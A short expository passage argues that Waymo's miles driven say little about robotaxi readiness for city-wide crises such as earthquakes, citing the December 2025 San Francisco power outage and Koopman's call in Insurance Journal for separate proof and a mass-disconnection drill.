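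Miles driven are the wrong measure of readiness for city-wide events. Waymo's fleet drove a great many miles in San Francisco before the December 2025 power cut, but they amounted to roughly one trial of an outage that size, and the company's procedures had worked in smaller ones. An earthquake could combine dark traffic signals, damaged roads, dead phone networks and streets full of people, and the fleet's crash rate gives almost no information about how the cars would cope. Koopman told Insurance Journal that he wants regulators to demand separate proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Part of that proof could come from a drill in which the company cuts the connection to several hundred cars at once and counts how many clear the road without help.
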